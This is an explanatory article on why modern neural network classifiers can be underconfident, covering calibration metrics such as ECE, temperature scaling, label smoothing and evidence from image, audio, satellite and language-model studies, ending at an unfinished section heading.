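# Why modern neural networks can be underconfident: data augmentation, regularisation and label smoothing

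## What underconfidence is and how it is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "goldfish" or "school bus". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that engineers tune on labelled examples. The network outputs a probability for every class as well as an answer. Those probabilities matter when people act on them, for instance when a hospital sends every scan with a low-probability diagnosis to a doctor for review.

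A classifier is underconfident when its answers are correct more often than the probabilities it assigns them imply. If it assigns 70% to each answer in a large batch and 80% of them are correct, it is underconfident on that batch. Overconfidence is the reverse. Several of the strongest recent image classifiers are underconfident, although for years after 2017 most researchers thought large networks were normally overconfident. The main suspected causes are training methods that alter the training images, soften the labels or keep the weights small. Most of the evidence comes from image classification, much of it from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

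### From raw scores to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class, the logit. Logits can be positive or negative and of any size. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to one. With K classes and logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, and the confidence is that probability, here 0.67. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three changes nothing, while doubling them to 4, 2 and 0 raises the confidence to 0.87. Accuracy is the share of images whose predicted class matches the label.

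Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, the paper that set the terms for most later work, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\text{prediction is correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

so that out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 are correct. No real network manages this exactly. The simplest summary of the miss is the confidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. It is negative for an underconfident model.

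A reliability diagram sorts predictions into bins by confidence (0.7 to 0.8, say) and plots the accuracy in each bin against the confidence. A calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal, and an underconfident model's curve lies above it because its accuracy exceeds its confidence. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) mistakenly puts underconfidence below the diagonal and overconfidence above it, so other descriptions are worth checking against the definition.

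### Expected calibration error, and what it hides

The number that papers usually report is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It takes the same bins, measures the distance between accuracy and mean confidence in each, and averages those distances, weighting each bin by its number of images:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\right|$$

Here n_b is the number of images in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 images that fall into two bins, and compare it with a second model whose confidence and accuracy are swapped:

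| Model | Bin | Images | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | upper | 600 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Underconfident | lower | 400 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Overconfident | upper | 600 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Overconfident | lower | 400 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The underconfident model has a mean confidence of 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.68. It gets 540 + 240 = 780 images right, so its accuracy is 0.78 and its confidence gap is −0.10. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.10. The overconfident model has a gap of +0.10 and the same ECE. Readers therefore cannot tell from a published ECE alone whether a model is underconfident, and a table of ECE values may mix underconfident and overconfident models without distinguishing them.

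The obvious fix is to drop the absolute value from ECE. Kim, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers*, do this and call the result signed ECE, and *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) introduces the same measure. Both papers subtract confidence from accuracy, so a positive value means underconfidence. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, subtract accuracy from confidence, as the confidence gap does. Whatever the choice of bins, signed ECE equals overall accuracy minus mean confidence, which is the confidence gap with its sign flipped.

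A drawback of the signed gap is that opposite errors can also cancel. If the lower bin in the example had a confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.50, the gap over all 1,000 images would be exactly zero, with an ECE of 0.12. This seems to be rare. In the experiments of *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, the signed and unsigned errors were usually very close in size, because most models were either overconfident or underconfident on nearly all their predictions. Reporting both numbers shows whether errors have cancelled. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) also prove that the error splits exactly into an overconfident part and an underconfident part, which they estimate separately. In the cancelling example, each part is 0.06.

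### Temperature as a test of direction

Temperature scaling is a repair applied after training that also works as a diagnosis. It divides every logit by one positive number T before the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

A temperature T above 1 shrinks the differences between logits and lowers the confidence, while a T below 1 does the opposite. The order of the classes stays the same, so the predictions and the accuracy do not change. One chooses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled images that the network did not train on. Cross-entropy is the average of −log(probability given to the true class).

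If a two-class model has confidence 0.80 on images it gets right 90% of the time, its logits differ by log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. A confidence of 0.90 needs a difference of log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, so the temperature T that corrects the model is 1.39/2.20, or about 0.63. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), two networks that classify brain-tumour scans were mildly underconfident, and the fitted temperature averaged a similar 0.62.

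The general reason that a best T below 1 marks underconfidence appears in Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*. They work with β = 1/T, so for them underconfidence means a best β above 1. The slope of the cross-entropy L as β changes is

$$\frac{dL}{d\beta} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,(\text{observed loss} - \text{expected loss})$$

where the expected loss is the one that would result if the labels really were random draws from the model's own probabilities. An underconfident model's probabilities imply more mistakes than it makes, so its observed loss is the smaller of the two. The slope at β = 1 is then negative, and raising β, which means lowering T, improves the fit. Since L is convex, its minimum must lie at a T below 1. The idea is old: Mattei and Loureiro trace it to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same parameter to test whether a set of probabilities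 "do not vary enough".

Temperature fitting minimises the loss, while the confidence gap compares confidence with accuracy, so the two tests can disagree slightly for a nearly calibrated model. A variant that picks T so that mean confidence equals accuracy removes the discrepancy. If the model makes no mistakes on the held-out images, the cross-entropy keeps falling as T approaches zero, so a low fitted temperature may show only that the sample was too small.

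The best temperature also depends on the dataset as well as the model. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, computed it for a range of classifiers on ImageNet and on ImageNet-C, which contains the same photographs with blur, pixelation and other damage at five levels of severity. Most of the models were slightly overconfident on the clean photographs. As the damage increased, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the models became more overconfident and the best temperature rose. (Their text describes the factor as multiplying the logits, but the values, above 1 for overconfident models, only make sense as a divisor.)

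Whether a model is underconfident depends on the data it is tested on. If it is underconfident on clean images, damaged images lower its accuracy towards its confidence, so its ECE can improve while its answers get worse. A temperature fitted on clean photographs then worsens calibration, because it raises confidence on images where the original, lower confidence was about right. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found this with EVA, a recent large image model. Temperature scaling made its ECE worse than no scaling by 0.018 at the fourth level of damage and 0.034 at the fifth.

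### Why training should give honest probabilities, and why it often did not

Cross-entropy is also the usual training loss, and in principle minimising it leads to calibrated probabilities. Suppose that 70% of blurry photographs of a certain kind show a wolf and 30% show a dog. If a network gives "wolf" the probability q on all of them, its average loss is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). This loss is 0.76 at q = 0.9 and 0.69 at q = 0.5, and it reaches its minimum of 0.61 at q = 0.7, so overconfidence and underconfidence both increase it. Statisticians call a loss proper if predicting the true probabilities minimises its average value.

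The argument depends on averaging over labels. With unlimited data, the blurry photograph would appear many times, sometimes with one label and sometimes with the other. In practice, each training image has one label, which is "one-hot", meaning probability 1 on the labelled class and 0 on the rest. A network with enough weights can learn to classify nearly every training image correctly, after which it can reduce the loss only by raising its confidence. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 on a correct answer cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. Softmax never quite reaches 1 with finite logits, so larger logits can always reduce the loss a little further, and the logits keep growing. The resulting confidence matches the network's near-perfect accuracy on the training images but is too high for new images, which it classifies less accurately.

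Guo and colleagues found that a network's accuracy can improve while its probabilities get worse. They trained a 110-layer ResNet, a standard type of deep image network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. For part of late training, the loss on test images rose while the test error fell from 29% to 27%.

They also found that the deep networks of the day were overconfident. In 2005, researchers had reported that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class problems. On CIFAR-100, LeNet, a five-layer network designed in 1998, had an ECE of 4.85%, and its average confidence was close to its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.53% and its confidence was well above its accuracy. On most of their image and text datasets, ECE before correction was between 4% and 10%. Greater depth and width, batch normalisation (a technique that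 rescales a network's internal signals during training) and lighter weight decay were all associated with worse calibration, though they acknowledged that they had not established causes.

Many later studies confirmed the result, and the belief that accurate modern networks are overconfident became widespread. In 2026, Mattei and Loureiro still described modern deep classifiers as often overconfident, though they doubted that overfitting fully explains this. Large networks can fit their training data completely without losing accuracy on new data, and theoretical work on simple models, including that of Bai and colleagues, has found that calibration does not steadily worsen as a model gains parameters. The overfitting explanation is still useful because it predicts that anything that stops a network from driving its training loss towards zero on one-hot labels should lower its confidence.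 That confidence may fall too far, leaving the network underconfident.

### Where ECE misleads

ECE has other faults besides ignoring the direction of miscalibration, and they affect most comparisons between models in this field. One is that sampling noise inflates it. In a bin of 25 images, the measured accuracy will typically be off by about 0.10 through chance alone if the true accuracy is 0.5, and by about 0.06 if it is 0.9. Because ECE uses absolute values, it counts chance deviations in either direction as error. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times, with 200 images and 15 equal-width bins each time, and the measured ECE was systematically well above zero. Bins that held equal numbers of images gave less biased results.

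This inflation is smaller for more accurate models, so it can distort comparisons between older, weaker networks and newer, stronger ones. Minderer and colleagues found that, among one family of ResNets after temperature scaling, ECE either rose or fell with classification error depending only on how many bins they used. Using more bins leaves fewer images in each, which adds noise. Too few bins make the ECE too low, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out.

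Papers also bin differently. Guo and colleagues used 15 equal-width bins, Hekler and colleagues used 15 bins with equal numbers of images, and Minderer and colleagues used 100 such bins, so a difference of about a percentage point between their figures means little. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method can reliably estimate the squared version of ECE from a finite sample without making assumptions about the model. The confidence gap and the best temperature don't depend on bins, so they are better evidence of underconfidence than any ECE.

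The usual form of ECE also uses only the top class's probability. If a network gives an image 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for fox, ECE uses the 0.6 and ignores how the other 0.4 is divided. In *CalArena*, a benchmark of methods for correcting probabilities after training, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) point out that full calibration, in which every class's probability matches its frequency, is a stronger requirement. They prefer to judge corrections by the improvement in a proper loss, which accounts for all the classes and also reflects any damage to the model's ability to tell them apart. The difference between top-class and full calibration matters for training methods that use softened labels, because those labels change the probabilities of the other classes as well as the top one.

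## Which current models are underconfident, and by how much

Most of the evidence that strong recent image classifiers are underconfident comes from a study Hekler and colleagues posted in June 2025. They tested six trained classifiers from timm, a public library of image models, on ImageNet without further training. The oldest is ResNet-50 (2016), a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. ViT-B/16 (2021) is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and combines information from all of them at every layer. Swin (2021) is a transformer that works within small windows of the image. The three newer models are ConvNeXt (2022), a convolutional network redesigned to resemble a transformer, and BEiT (2022) and EVA (2023), transformers first trained to fill in hidden parts of images.

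The main test set was 90% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, and the other 10% was used to fit corrections such as temperature scaling. Hekler and colleagues then repeated the measurements on 97 shifted versions of ImageNet. Of these, 95 come from ImageNet-C, which has 19 kinds of damage at five levels each. The other two are ImageNet-V2, with 10,000 new photographs collected by following the original ImageNet procedure, and ImageNet-A, with 7,500 new photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them.

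On the ordinary photographs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT were underconfident, while ResNet, ViT and Swin were not. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for ViT. If nearly all of ConvNeXt's bins are underconfident, its mean confidence was about 77%, roughly nine points below its accuracy, because the ECE then approximately equals the gap between the two.

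Sampling noise cannot explain a difference this large. With about 45,000 photographs in 15 bins, chance typically adds less than 0.01 to the ECE, however unevenly the photographs fall into the bins. The pattern also held with 25 and 50 bins and with other ways of averaging the error. Hekler and colleagues describe an inverse relationship, in which calibration error grows as classification error shrinks, but six models are too few to establish a general trend.

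This result partly reverses a 2021 finding by Minderer and colleagues that the newest image models, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated. ViT is still among the best calibrated. The underconfident models appeared a year or two later, so whatever lowered their confidence probably entered common use around then.

### Why these models look better on harder images

When Hekler and colleagues damaged the photographs more severely, the ECE of the older models rose and that of the newer models fell, although the newer models were also making more mistakes. Their accuracy was falling towards their low confidence, and the change in the confidence gap gives the size of the effect:

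$$\text{gap}_{\text{shifted}} = \text{gap}_{\text{clean}} + d, \qquad d = (\text{fall in accuracy}) - (\text{fall in mean confidence})$$

Accuracy usually falls further than confidence, so d is positive. When d is 0.03, a model that starts with a gap of +0.03 moves to +0.06, and its calibration gets worse. ConvNeXt starts at about −0.094, so the same d moves it to −0.064 and its calibration improves. Its gap reaches zero when d is about 0.094. Beyond that point ConvNeXt is overconfident, but it is worse calibrated than on clean images only once d exceeds about 0.188.

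The ImageNet-V2 figures fit this account. ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the three newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the three older ones. If each model's calibration errors run mostly in one direction, these changes are rough estimates of d. The two ranges overlap, so the new photographs pushed both groups towards overconfidence by similar amounts. The newer models' ECE fell because they started out underconfident, so the drop is not evidence that their confidence follows difficulty more closely.

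The same arithmetic shows at what point a temperature fitted on clean images starts to do harm. Such a temperature leaves an error of about d on shifted images. The uncorrected model does better than that once d is more than half the size of its original gap. EVA had already passed this point on ImageNet-V2, where scaling made its ECE worse. On ImageNet-A the correction harmed the newer models more generally, so those photographs must have cancelled at least half of their underconfidence. (ImageNet-A is a poor place to compare them with ResNet-50, since its photographs were picked to defeat that network.)

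Cancellation seems to explain only part of the newer models' robustness. Even after recalibration on ordinary photographs, which removes their initial underconfidence, they had lower ECE than the older models under severe shift.

If cancellation matters this much, training methods designed to lower confidence should also help under shift. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) compared training methods on eight image classification tasks with natural shifts. Combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation, which penalises a network for concentrating its probability on few classes, gave the best-calibrated uncorrected probabilities under shift. Because both methods lower confidence, a model that looks well calibrated on shifted data may be underconfident on the data it was designed for.

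### The causes that the ImageNet study leaves open

Hekler and colleagues measured the underconfidence but did not test what causes it. They name three possible causes: network design, the size and variety of the pretraining data (used in the first round of training, before a network learns its final task), and training methods such as stronger augmentation and regularisation. The older and newer models differ in all three, so comparing finished models cannot separate their effects. That would require training many large networks that differ in one ingredient at a time, which the researchers considered beyond the scope of their study.

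When they retrained four of the network types on medical images, the more accurate models were again better calibrated, so they attributed the unusual behaviour on ImageNet to training rather than network design. However, retraining changes the data, the number of classes and the training recipe together, so this result is a clue to the cause but does not isolate it.

### Brain scans: two architectures, one recipe

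*Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, a smaller study from 2026, used the same recipe to train two networks to sort brain scans into three tumour types and "no tumour". The networks, ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50, were not underconfident in the ImageNet comparison. The author, Medhansh Sharma, started from pretrained weights and trained only the upper layers and a new classification head on 4,979 scans. The recipe included label smoothing of 0.1, dropout of 0.3 in the head and weight decay of 0.01. The only data augmentation was a random horizontal flip.

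Over five training runs each, ViT averaged 96.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.066, and ResNet averaged 96.4% and 0.072. Both were underconfident, with an average best temperature of 0.62. The two architectures are very different, but they had nearly the same calibration error when trained with the same recipe. Heavy augmentation cannot be the cause, because the recipe didn't include it.

Sharma suspects that label smoothing caused the underconfidence, and the size of the error supports this. With smoothing of 0.1 and four classes, a network that fitted the softened labels perfectly would give 0.9p + 0.025 to a class whose calibrated probability is p. For ViT, an average p of 0.962 becomes a confidence of 0.891, a gap of about −0.07. The measured errors were almost exactly that size. The calculation assumes that the networks would otherwise have been calibrated, and Sharma did not check this by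 training a network without label smoothing.

Nearly half of the 7,200 scans belong to groups of near-duplicates. Sharma kept each group entirely in either the training or the test data, but the dataset has no patient identifiers, so different scans of one patient may still appear in both. That would make the test easier than real use. On new patients, accuracy would probably fall more than confidence, which would reduce the underconfidence.

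### Bird recordings: the same network with opposite errors

Underconfidence also occurs outside image classification. Schwinger, McEwen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers*, tested four networks that identify birds in sound recordings. Several species can sing at once, so the networks give each species a separate probability, and these need not sum to one. A network is underconfident here if species are present more often than its probabilities imply. The table gives each model's mean gap between probability and frequency, in percentage points, and the number of the eight datasets on which it was underconfident.

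| Model | Network type | Gap, all recordings | Datasets with underconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perch v2 | EfficientNet (convolutional) | −0.9 | 8 |
| ConvNeXt-BS | ConvNeXt | −1.1 | 8 |
| AudioProtoPNet | ConvNeXt with a different final stage | +4.4 | 2 |
| BirdMAE | vision transformer | +7.0 | 1 |

Some sites have much larger gaps than the overall figures. For Perch v2, the gap ranged from −1.4 points on one dataset to −22.5 on another. Most training clips come from people pointing a microphone at one bird, while the test recordings come from fixed microphones that pick up everything around them. This kind of shift between training and test data made the image models more overconfident, but two of the four bird models were still underconfident on every dataset.

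ConvNeXt-BS and AudioProtoPNet both use the ConvNeXt design and the same training collection, but they differ in the final stage, which in AudioProtoPNet compares each recording with learned typical patterns for each species. Their calibration errors are mostly in opposite directions, so neither the ConvNeXt design nor the training data determines whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

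Schwinger and colleagues mention extensive or advanced augmentation for the two underconfident models and not for the other two, which fits the idea that augmentation lowers confidence. But they do not give full recipes, so the pattern may only reflect how they described the models. On two tropical datasets, the reliability diagram for ConvNeXt-BS indicates overconfidence although the average gap is negative, a disagreement they leave for later work.

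### Satellite images: overconfidence under shift

Large pretrained image models are not always underconfident. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) compared eight geospatial foundation models, which are pretrained on satellite or aerial images for use on many tasks, with seven networks pretrained on ordinary photographs and one baseline that used random filters. For each classification task, they froze the network and trained only a single final layer. They penalised large weights in that layer and chose the strength of the penalty based on accuracy.

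On clean images the two pretrained groups were almost equal. Averaged over four datasets, the satellite networks had an accuracy of 84.7% and an ECE of 0.034, against 83.9% and 0.038 for the others. Lehmann and colleagues then added artificial clouds, sensor noise and motion blur at five levels. Almost every model was overconfident, and increasingly so as the damage grew. Under clouds, mean accuracy fell from 84% to 34% at the third level and 15% at the fifth. The table gives the ECE:

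| Networks | Clean | Cloud level 1 | Cloud level 3 | Cloud level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite pretraining, mean of 8 | 0.034 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary photographs, mean of 7 | 0.038 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Swin-Tiny (one of the 7) | 0.064 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.32 |

Swin-Tiny had the worst calibration of all 16 networks on clean images but the best at the second cloud level and above. This is what we would expect from a network that starts out underconfident, because its underconfidence would cancel some of the overconfidence that clouds cause. The effect of temperature scaling also suggests that it started out underconfident. A temperature fitted on clean images raised Swin-Tiny's ECE by 0.083 at the heaviest cloud level. The network gave so many wrong answers there that it must have been overconfident, so the temperature must have raised its confidence further. The fitted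 temperature was therefore probably below 1, which indicates underconfidence on clean images.

Networks pretrained on satellite images had a larger ECE than those pretrained on ordinary photographs in all 15 combinations of damage type and level. Lehmann and colleagues could not rule out augmentation as the reason. Pretraining on ordinary photographs often includes blurring and colour changes, whereas satellite pretraining relies mostly on cropping, flipping and masking. The two groups of networks also differ in architecture and size, and a network trained on blurred images may be more accurate on them.

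### Where overconfidence is still the rule

Language models are the clearest exception to the newer pattern of underconfidence. Their confidence can be measured by the percentage they state, the probability they assign to the words of their answer, or how often they give the same answer when asked repeatedly. Most studies find overconfidence by at least one of these measures.

Forecasting questions are a demanding test because their answers are not yet known when the training data ends. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) used 300 questions from Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. All the leading late-2025 models it tested were overconfident, with ECEs from 0.120 (Claude Opus 4.5) to 0.395 (GPT-5.2-XHigh). Newer models have since replaced both, but later work on other models also finds overconfidence. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026),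 a model answered about 37% of questions correctly with an average stated confidence near 50%.

Classification tasks give similar results. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, gave language models a few labelled examples in the prompt and asked them to label new text. Before correction, the average ECE was 12.2% for Gemini-2.5-flash and 18.3% for Phi-4-mini, but Qwen-3.5-9B was already reasonably well calibrated. The paper describes modern language models as generally overconfident.

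*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that the best temperature for Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, was 3.3 on two-choice questions about latitude. That temperature lowers a raw confidence of 99% to 80%. The brain-scan networks needed their confidence raised instead.

Whether a model appears overconfident or underconfident can depend on how its confidence is measured. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) examined language models that grade other models' answers. The confidence these models stated in writing was generally too high. When confidence was instead measured by agreement between repeated answers, Llama models were still overconfident, but a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was underconfident. Findings about a classifier's softmax probabilities therefore do not transfer directly to the percentages that a chatbot writes.

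In a 2026 paper also called *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler and colleagues tested five pretrained models that forecast time series, such as electricity demand or sales. They found these models better calibrated than two baseline models, with no consistent lean towards overconfidence or underconfidence.

Sometimes a low best temperature has nothing to do with augmentation or regularisation. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. In one run the confidence signal was nearly constant across images, and the best temperature on clean images was 0.50, which would normally indicate marked underconfidence. Rescaling with that temperature cut the ECE on clean images from 0.090 to 0.002, but raised it from 0.650 to 0.756 in severe low light. A model with fixed confidence is underconfident on tasks where its accuracy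 is higher than that confidence and overconfident where it is lower, so the temperature of 0.50 mainly reflected how easy the clean images were.

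## Label smoothing

Of the training methods suspected of causing underconfidence, label smoothing has the clearest link to it, because it lowers the confidence in the labels themselves. A network that fits these labels perfectly is underconfident by an amount that can be calculated in advance.

### How the method changes the labels

Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, introduced label smoothing to improve Inception, a family of convolutional networks. They expected overfitting because one-hot labels push logits to grow without limit. They also expected this growth to make the network slow to adapt, because the gradient of the loss with respect to each logit cannot exceed 1 in size, however large the logits are.

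Their remedy was to change the targets. If y_k is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class, the smoothed target for class k is

$$t_k = (1-\varepsilon)\,y_k + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

where K is the number of classes and ε sets the strength. They used ε = 0.1 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so the labelled class has a target of 0.9001 and each of the other 999 has 0.0001. Accuracy improved by about 0.2 percentage points. They described the method openly as a way to make the model less confident, and accepted that this might not suit someone who wants the best possible likelihood. The value 0.1 is still a common choice: *probly* (2026), which compares methods for estimating uncertainty, fixes ε at 0.1 in its benchmark.

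Szegedy and colleagues also interpreted the smoothed target as the average label you would get by replacing an image's label, with probability ε, with a class drawn at random. *Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing* (2020) makes the same point about training on randomly flipped labels. For ImageNet with ε = 0.1, smoothing has the same average effect as flipping 9.99% of the labels to a wrong class. A network trained this way learns probabilities that would be right if one label in ten were wrong, but the test labels do not contain that extra noise.

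### Why a perfect fit is underconfident

Take a group of images that the network cannot tell apart, and let p_k be the share of them that belong to class k. Averaged over the group, the one-hot label y_k equals p_k, so the smoothed target averages (1 − ε)p_k + ε/K. Cross-entropy is linear in the targets, which means that the average loss over the group equals the loss against the average target. That loss is lowest when the network's output matches the average target, just as the best output for the blurry wolf photographs was 0.7. The network's probability q_k for each class is therefore

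$$q_k = (1-\varepsilon)\,p_k + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

If 70% of a set of blurry photographs show a wolf and 30% a dog, a network that fits smoothed ImageNet labels assigns a probability of 0.6301 to wolf and 0.2701 to dog. The other 998 classes share the remaining 0.0998, although none of the photographs show them.

Subtracting p from q gives the confidence gap for a predicted class with true probability p:

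$$q - p = -\varepsilon\left(p - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

The gap is negative whenever p is above 1/K, which is always true of the most likely class unless all classes are equally likely. It is also largest for the images that the network should be most certain about. These are the values for ε = 0.1 and K = 1,000:

| True probability of the predicted class | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.900 | −0.100 |
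| 0.86 | 0.774 | −0.086 |
| 0.70 | 0.630 | −0.070 |
| 0.40 | 0.360 | −0.040 |

The order of the classes does not change, so the accuracy stays the same while the confidence falls. The top row gives the maximum confidence, since no true probability can exceed 1. This maximum also limits the logits. A confidence of 0.9001, with 0.0001 for each other class, requires a logit difference of log(9001), or about 9.1, whereas one-hot labels set no limit on the difference.

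The second row nearly matches the accuracy and mean confidence of ConvNeXt in the ImageNet study by Hekler and colleagues. Smoothing of 0.1 would be enough to produce a gap that size in an otherwise calibrated network. But the match does not prove that smoothing caused the gap, because other parts of a modern training recipe may also lower confidence.

Reversing the formula gives the exact correction, p = (q − ε/K)/(1 − ε). It is linear in the probabilities, whereas temperature scaling raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales them all to sum to one. The two can give noticeably different answers. A temperature of 0.8 turns the ceiling value of 0.9001 into 0.989, which is nearly right for an image whose class is certain. The same temperature turns the wolf's 0.630 into 0.733, when the right answer is 0.70, because it exaggerates the difference between wolf and dog, whose ratio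 was already correct. The linear correction gets both right in theory, but real networks do not fit their targets exactly. It turns an output of 0.95 into 1.055, which is not a probability. (Smoothing may also harm the ranking of predictions from most to least reliable, which is a separate problem from their scale.)

### How the error grows with the strength of smoothing

Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2021), in *The Devil is in the Margin*, trained a ResNet-50 with five values of ε on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They wanted to compare smoothing with their own penalty, but their results also test the formula. If the network fits its targets and would be calibrated without smoothing, its mean confidence should be lower than its accuracy by ε × (accuracy − 1/200), the value calculated in the last column.

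| ε | Accuracy (%) | Measured ECE (%) | Calculated underconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.0 | 3.73 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 65.8 | 3.17 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 65.0 | 6.53 | 6.5 |
| 0.2 | 65.4 | 12.05 | 13.0 |
| 0.3 | 65.6 | 18.04 | 19.5 |

Accuracy hardly changed, so the growth in ECE comes almost entirely from the change in confidence. The calculated figures are within 1.5 points of the measured ones at every non-zero smoothing strength. The close match is a little lucky, because the calculation assumes that the unsmoothed network was perfectly calibrated, and it was slightly overconfident.

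The reliability diagrams indicate overconfidence without smoothing and mostly underconfidence with ε = 0.05. The error changed direction but stayed about the same size, so it is easy to misread the ε = 0.05 row, which has the lowest ECE, as evidence that smoothing improved calibration.

### Why smoothing often improves calibration

The main objection to this account is that researchers have repeatedly found smoothed networks to be better calibrated. The best-known evidence comes from *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019), which compared networks trained on one-hot labels, the same networks after temperature scaling, and networks trained on smoothed labels. The table gives the ECE for each, with the fitted temperature or the value of ε in brackets. In the translation task, the classes are the possible next pieces of text.

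| Task | Network | One-hot labels | One-hot labels, rescaled | Smoothed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56 | 0.150 | 0.021 (T = 1.9) | 0.024 (ε = 0.05) |
| ImageNet | Inception-v4 | 0.071 | 0.022 (T = 1.4) | 0.035 (ε = 0.1) |
| English to German | Transformer | 0.056 | 0.018 (T = 1.13) | 0.019 (ε = 0.1) |

Smoothing cut the ECE by half or more in each case, which is consistent with the formula. All three one-hot networks had a best temperature above 1, so they were overconfident to begin with. Lowering an overconfident network's confidence brings it closer to the network's accuracy, but doing the same to a network that is already calibrated makes its calibration worse.

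On CIFAR-100, smoothing lowered confidence by much more than the formula alone would. The one-hot network was about 72% accurate and overconfident by about 15 points, so its mean confidence was near 87%. Applying the formula with ε = 0.05 would lower that to about 83%, still some ten points too high. The smoothed network's measured ECE was 0.024, so its mean confidence was within 2.4 points of its accuracy, and the actual drop was around 12 points or more.

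The extra fall probably occurs because smoothing limits overfitting. With smoothed labels, the loss starts to rise once the confidence passes the target, so the logits stop growing. Müller and colleagues saw this in plots of the network's last hidden layer, where the values were much larger without smoothing. Smoothing therefore removes some of the confidence that comes from memorising the training set, and trains the network to output probabilities that allow for label noise absent from the test set.

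The outcome depends on how much overconfidence there was to remove. Liu and colleagues applied ε = 0.05 to two very different tasks and reported the ECE and the best temperature:

| Task | One-hot: ECE (%) | One-hot: best T | Smoothed: ECE (%) | Smoothed: best T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news articles into 20 topics | 22.75 | 3.1 | 8.07 | 1.2 |
| Identifying 200 species of bird in photographs | 6.75 | 1.2 | 5.16 | 0.9 |

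Smoothing left the news classifier slightly overconfident because it had been very overconfident to begin with, but the same smoothing made the mildly overconfident bird classifier underconfident. ECE fell in both cases. After temperature scaling, the one-hot networks had the lower ECE on both tasks, at 3.01% against 3.69% for news and 2.00% against 3.05% for birds. The dependence on initial overconfidence may also explain why smoothing seemed to help in 2019 but looks harmful in some later models. If a training recipe already limits overconfidence through strong augmentation, the usual ε of 0.1 has less to correct and can push confidence below accuracy.

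In the translation task, Müller and colleagues measured cross-entropy on the real labels as well as ECE. The network trained on one-hot labels had a lower cross-entropy than the smoothed network at every temperature they tried, although the smoothed network produced better translations. The ECE figures do not show the smoothed network's higher cross-entropy.

*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller et al., 2019) also reports a drawback when a small network, the student, learns to copy the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. A teacher trained on handwritten digits with one-hot labels and dropout had an error of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. Replacing dropout with label smoothing improved the teacher to 0.59% but worsened the student to 0.91%. The paper's explanation is that smoothing makes all the wrong classes about equally unlikely, so the outputs no longer show that one image of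 a poodle looks more like a different breed than another poodle image does. The student's results suggest that smoothing removes information from the probabilities as well as changing their scale.

### Changing the amount of smoothing alone

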